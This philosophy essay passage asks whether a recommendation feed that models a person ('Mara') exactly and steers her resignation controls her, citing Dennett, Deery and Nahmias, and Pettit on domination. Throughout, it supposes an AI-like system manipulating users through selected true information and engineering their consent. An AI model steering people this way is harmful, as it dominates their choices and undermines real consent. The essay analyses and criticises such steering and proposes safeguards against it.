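In *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom*, Dennett (2017) makes freedom from another agent's control one of six features of a person whom others can fairly praise, blame or punish. Such a person is also well informed, has roughly well-ordered desires, responds to reasons, can be punished, and could have done otherwise in a sense that determinism allows. Because all six features come in degrees, Dennett declines to say exactly where responsibility begins in Pereboom's series of cases, just as biologists can't point to the birth at which reptiles became mammals.

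In the feed version, Mara could have every feature on this list except freedom from another's control. Dennett, who argued that predictable beings have goals, seems to have thought that losing that freedom would matter a great deal. According to *Just Deserts*, Philosophy Now's review of his debate with the philosopher Gregg Caruso, he granted that people would have no free will if others could routinely control their choices. But he thought that such control was very difficult outside philosophers' thought experiments, and that the past does not control anyone.

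His position is more complicated than this, however. In a foreword to Dennett and Caruso's *Just Deserts* (2021), Pereboom describes free will in Dennett's sense as a capacity to respond rationally to one's natural and social surroundings. Mara keeps that capacity in the feed version, and the system relies on it. If she still lacks free will, free will must also depend on who arranges the surroundings.

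Dennett uses rock, paper, scissors to explain why this might be so. In ordinary life, he thinks, it makes no difference whether a person's choices involve real chance or are fully determined. He compares this to a lottery, which is just as fair if somebody draws the winning number before the tickets go on sale, as long as nobody can discover it. But he admits that if he were playing for high stakes against an all-knowing and all-powerful opponent, he would want determinism to be false. A player is vulnerable when an opponent can find out what he is going to do and wants to exploit it. For the same reason, Dennett argues in his 2019 lecture that self-control requires people to keep their thinking private, but not to be absolutely unpredictable.

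According to Yee's 1993 review of *Elbow Room*, Dennett blames most worries about free will on bogeymen, imagined powers that could interfere with people's choices. A system with an exact model of Mara would be a real power of this kind.

This system may not fit Dennett's description of a controller, though. It picks one reading list, sends it and never needs to correct anything, so it looks more like the thrower of a stone than the pilot of a drone. The best reply is that the correcting happened earlier, when the system tried thousands of lists on its model of Mara and discarded those that failed. The feedback came from the model rather than from her. The system could also have got her to stay if that had been its goal, and *Elbow Room* treats this ability as central to control.

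Feedback can also make up for a poor model. Suppose the influencer who picks at random can see whether a framing worked and, if it didn't, try another. He succeeds within three attempts about 71% of the time and needs at most eight, because only seven framings fail. This assumes that Mara responds to each framing as if it were the first, but a real person would probably become suspicious by the third letter. With an exact model, the influencer sends only one letter, so Mara has no failed attempts to notice.

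The forum post *Autonomy, freedom and control* says that how much one can control something depends on the ways one can affect it and on how well one can model it. In the example, the ten framings are the ways of affecting Mara. If an influencer can send only one framing, and it is among the seven that fail, even an exact model of her is no use. But a better model gives more control to an influencer who can choose from all ten. On this view, the model's precision does matter, because it can allow an influencer who was only one of many causes of Mara's behaviour to control it.

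Some critics deny that Dennett is entitled to distinguish causation from control. In *Why Dennett is Still Wrong About Free Will*, Miessler recounts four ways someone might come to buy a healthy cereal: on a doctor's advice, because of a health fact on the box, because of a picture of a beautiful woman on the box, or because a brain implant compels them. Dennett says that all four are causes, but that being caused to do something is not the same as being controlled. Miessler finds this a curious thing for a determinist to say, but the distinction doesn't depend on whether determinism is true. Even in a fully deterministic house, a thermostat controls the temperature while a draught merely affects it, because only the thermostat would act differently if the room became too warm.

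The feed is hard to place among these four. It gives Mara information, as the doctor does, but it succeeds every time, as the implant does. And unlike a cereal box, which shows every shopper the same picture, the feed selects what to show each person based on how that person will respond.

### The source of a resignation

In 2017, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed a way to identify the source of an action without reference to monitoring or correcting. *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, by Tierney and Glick, describes their test before criticising it. The test counts one thing as a cause of another if changing the first would change the second. By that standard, Mara's decision and the influencer's plan are both causes of her resignation. The source of an action is the cause with the strongest link to it, meaning the link that holds across the widest range of changes to the cause itself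 and to the circumstances.

Deery and Nahmias apply this to a version of Mele's story about the goddess Diana. Danny, who lives in a deterministic universe, finds a wallet containing $500 and its owner's identity card. He thinks it over and keeps the money. Manny leads exactly the same life and also keeps the money, but Diana assembled the zygote he grew from so that he would. If a police officer had turned up, neither man would have kept the money. But Diana would have foreseen the officer and carried out her plan slightly differently, so her decision leads to the theft in more circumstances than Manny's does. Deery and Nahmias conclude that Danny can be responsible for his theft because he is its source, but Manny can't be because the source of his theft is Diana, even though both men's actions are determined.

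To apply the test to Mara, imagine twenty ways her week could have gone. In eighteen of them, she resigns once she has decided to. In the other two she puts the letter away, for instance because her manager offers her shorter hours as she reaches his door. An influencer who picks framings at random would get her to resign in about six of the twenty, and one with the four-in-five model in about sixteen. In both cases her decision has the stronger link to the outcome, so she is the source. But an influencer with an exact model who can also take the manager's offer into account would succeed in all twenty, so he is the source.

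On this account, improving a model can move the source of a person's action outside her without changing anything about her. If a goal is her own only when she is the source of what she does for it, then the premise that the model's precision doesn't determine whose goal she pursues is false. Her agency is not in question, since Deery and Nahmias accept that Manny has all the psychological features that compatibilists usually require for free will, and that his decision is an actual cause of the theft.

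However, the account's sharp cutoff is hard to believe. In the example, the source of Mara's resignation switches from her to the influencer when his success rate rises above 90%. This means she is fully the source if he would have succeeded in seventeen weeks out of twenty, but not the source at all if he would have succeeded in nineteen.

Tierney and Glick object that the account combines two kinds of causal strength that can conflict. Suppose a mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday. If we vary the cause, the assassin's decision has the stronger link to the death, because she could have killed the victim on many other days and by many other methods, while the boss chose only whether to hire someone and whom. If we vary the circumstances, the boss's order has the stronger link. The assassin might not have bothered to kill for fun if she had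 a cold, but she would still have done it for pay, and if she had failed, the boss could have hired somebody else.

If the source must have the stronger link in both respects, neither is the source, so neither is responsible for the murder. If one respect is enough, both are sources, but then Manny is also a source of his theft, and the difference between him and Danny disappears. Treating being a source as a matter of degree has the same result, since Manny's link to the theft is exactly as strong as Danny's. Deery and Nahmias could instead say that changes in circumstances count for more. But a pothole may lead to a crash in more circumstances than a driver's inattention does, and nobody would excuse the inattentive driver for that reason.

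The last objection is the most useful for thinking about Mara because it suggests that the strength of a link matters less than what is at the other end. A pothole has no aims, and neither does a commute. If Mara hates her commute so much that she would resign in almost any week, the commute may be very strongly linked to her resignation, but nobody would say she was carrying out its purposes. The two ideas work better together than either does alone, because Dennett's requirement that a controller have an aim excludes the commute, while comparing the links shows how far an actual influencer's aim explains what she does.

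Deery and Nahmias have since argued, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, that determinism does not make perfect prediction possible in any world with laws of nature like ours. If so, Diana could not exist, and arguments that rely on her fail. That might save compatibilism from Mele's argument, but it would give Mara little protection, because an influencer who succeeds 99% of the time with each of the five things he wants from her still gets all five about 95% of the time.

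### Living in someone else's power

A person can object to being steered without claiming that she has lost control of her actions or is no longer their source. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree when they are subject to another's will. He told Prospect, in *Just freedom*, that nobody can be free under another person's thumb, "even if that other person is really nice to you". He takes the idea from the Romans, who used *dominatio* for what a slave suffered under a master. In an interview with Persuasion, he says they illustrated it with a slave whose master is kind and gentle. Shand (2014), reviewing Pettit's book *Just Freedom*, compares such a person to a horse on a loose rein, which goes where it likes but still has a rider who can pick up the reins at any moment.

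Suppose the feed persuades Mara by her own standards, without impairing her judgement or withholding any relevant facts. Her goals then pass the structural tests, and probably most of the historical ones too. She can still complain that whether she left depended on the system's goals. She would have the same complaint in the forecast version if the system could start steering her at any time. If it had no way of affecting her, she would have no grounds for this complaint, however accurate its forecasts were.

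If what matters is being subject to another's will, as Pettit says, then whether that will can prevail unchecked should matter more than how it prevails. A defender of the feed could object that choosing which true articles Mara reads isn't interference, because it doesn't take away any of her options. She could have stayed, and nobody threatened her or lied to her. But if an exact modeller can always get the result it wants, it doesn't need to take away her options, just as a prison governor who knew that no prisoner would try the door could leave it unlocked.

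Only something with a will of its own can be subject to another's will in this sense. A cook has complete power over a kettle without wronging it, because the kettle doesn't want anything. So anyone who objects on Pettit's grounds to what the feed does to Mara must accept that she is an agent, which is the conclusion of the argument about finer modelling. They can't say that the feed dominates her now and also that its steering has turned her into a mere instrument. The objection can still cover the most extreme cases, because someone who alters her brain overnight wrongs the woman who went to bed, even if he leaves nobody who could object in the morning.

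This connection between domination and agency gives critics of steering a reason to be careful about how they describe its victims. The claim that people who follow their feeds are no longer real agents sounds like an attack on the companies that run the feeds, but it also gives those companies, and everyone else, an excuse to disregard what those people say they want.

### What steered people are owed

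Some people, including young children and people who are lonely, grieving or exhausted, are easy to steer even for a crude influencer. It makes sense to say that their choices deserve as much respect as anyone else's, and that they have the same claim to direct their own lives but need more protection to do so. In the example of the ten framings, someone who would leave after nine of them is much easier to steer than Mara for an influencer who picks at random, but equally easy for one with an exact model. If being easy to steer lowered a person's standing, an improvement in an influencer's software could lower everyone's.

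Mara's colleagues can also excuse her for breaking a promise to finish a project and still ask what she wants to do about the job. On Dennett's list, being under another agent's control counts against blaming someone, which seems fair if the feed led her to break the promise. But the same list describes who can take part in what Dennett calls the Moral Agents Club, whose members accept responsibility in return for the freedom to run their own lives. If her colleagues, out of sympathy, conclude that she isn't responsible for anything she does, they may also stop relying on her word or asking her opinion, and she would lose more from that than she lost from the feed.

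If many people were in her position, it might not be possible to excuse them all. *Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism* (2022) argues that a condition that applies to everyone affects our practices of holding people responsible differently from the manipulation of a single person. We can excuse one person while holding everyone else to the usual standard, but a society can't easily do without that standard. The complaint about domination, however, is just as strong when everyone is dominated, since a slave has no less to complain about if everyone else is a slave too.

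One way to protect people from being steered would be to have them reconsider their decision under conditions the influencer doesn't control. Suppose Mara's resignation takes effect only if she confirms it a week later, after someone else shows her one of the ten framings at random. If the effect of the first reading has worn off by then, she confirms 30% of the time. An influencer with an exact model then gets her to leave 30% of the time instead of always, and one who picks a framing at random gets her to leave 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) instead of 30%. A colleague who would leave after reading any of the ten is delayed by only a week. The rule makes people harder to steer without anyone having to decide what is good for them, but it fails if the influencer can also choose what Mara reads during that week.

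### Kind steering and steering by consent

Steering doesn't always seem wrong. The commenter who imagined a superintelligence arranging for two strangers to meet compared this to a friend seating two people together at a dinner party, and would count that as help if the friend did it skilfully. A system might steer Mara out of a job that was making her ill, and ten years later she might be grateful. It would be strange to say she was wronged in the same way as someone whom a rival firm had tricked into leaving.

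Pettit can agree that a kind master is far better than a cruel one and still deny that the slave is free. He supports this with an argument about flattery, which IEET's *Freedom* explains using Mary Wollstonecraft's description of wives who ingratiate themselves with their husbands. The law and custom of the time let a wife act only with her husband's permission. If freedom were only the absence of interference, she could make herself free by keeping him so pleased that he never wanted to interfere. Pettit finds this absurd, because her freedom would depend on how well she flattered him. Mara would be in the same position if she learned to write cheerful reviews of the feed so that its owner would leave her alone.

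Critics such as Ian Carter reply that Pettit's idea adds little in practice, because we reach the same judgements about how free people are if we consider only interference. One argument for this is that husbands and masters change their minds, so a wife or slave who depends on a man's goodwill is always likely to face interference eventually. For human masters this is quite convincing. The two views differ about a system that is certain to stay kind, because the chance of unwelcome interference is then zero. Someone who counts only interference would say that Mara has lost nothing by living under such a system, while Pettit would say that she still has a master. His objection doesn't depend on doubting that a superintelligence would be benevolent, so people who are confident that it would be still need to answer him. The dinner party is a poor model for this system, since the host chooses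 only the seats, and the guests can leave early or never speak to each other again.

Whether a person consents to being influenced matters more than whether the influence is kind. Pettit holds that interference does not dominate a person who has herself instructed it. Dennett describes a factory worker who handcuffs herself to safety levers that will jerk her hands out of a punch press each time she feeds it metal. She doesn't choose each movement of the levers, but she decided in advance that they should move her hands. Mara could likewise ask a system to choose her reading so that she stops working in the evenings. Even if it steered her every night, it would serve a goal she had set, as long as she could cancel the arrangement.

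Meaningful consent is hard to get when the influencer can predict the answer. If three of the ten ways of asking Mara for permission would get a yes, an influencer with an exact model of her can always get permission by picking one of those three. He can also keep it by never showing her anything that would make her withdraw it. Her agreement means something only if someone he doesn't steer asks her, asks again from time to time, and can stop him if she says no.
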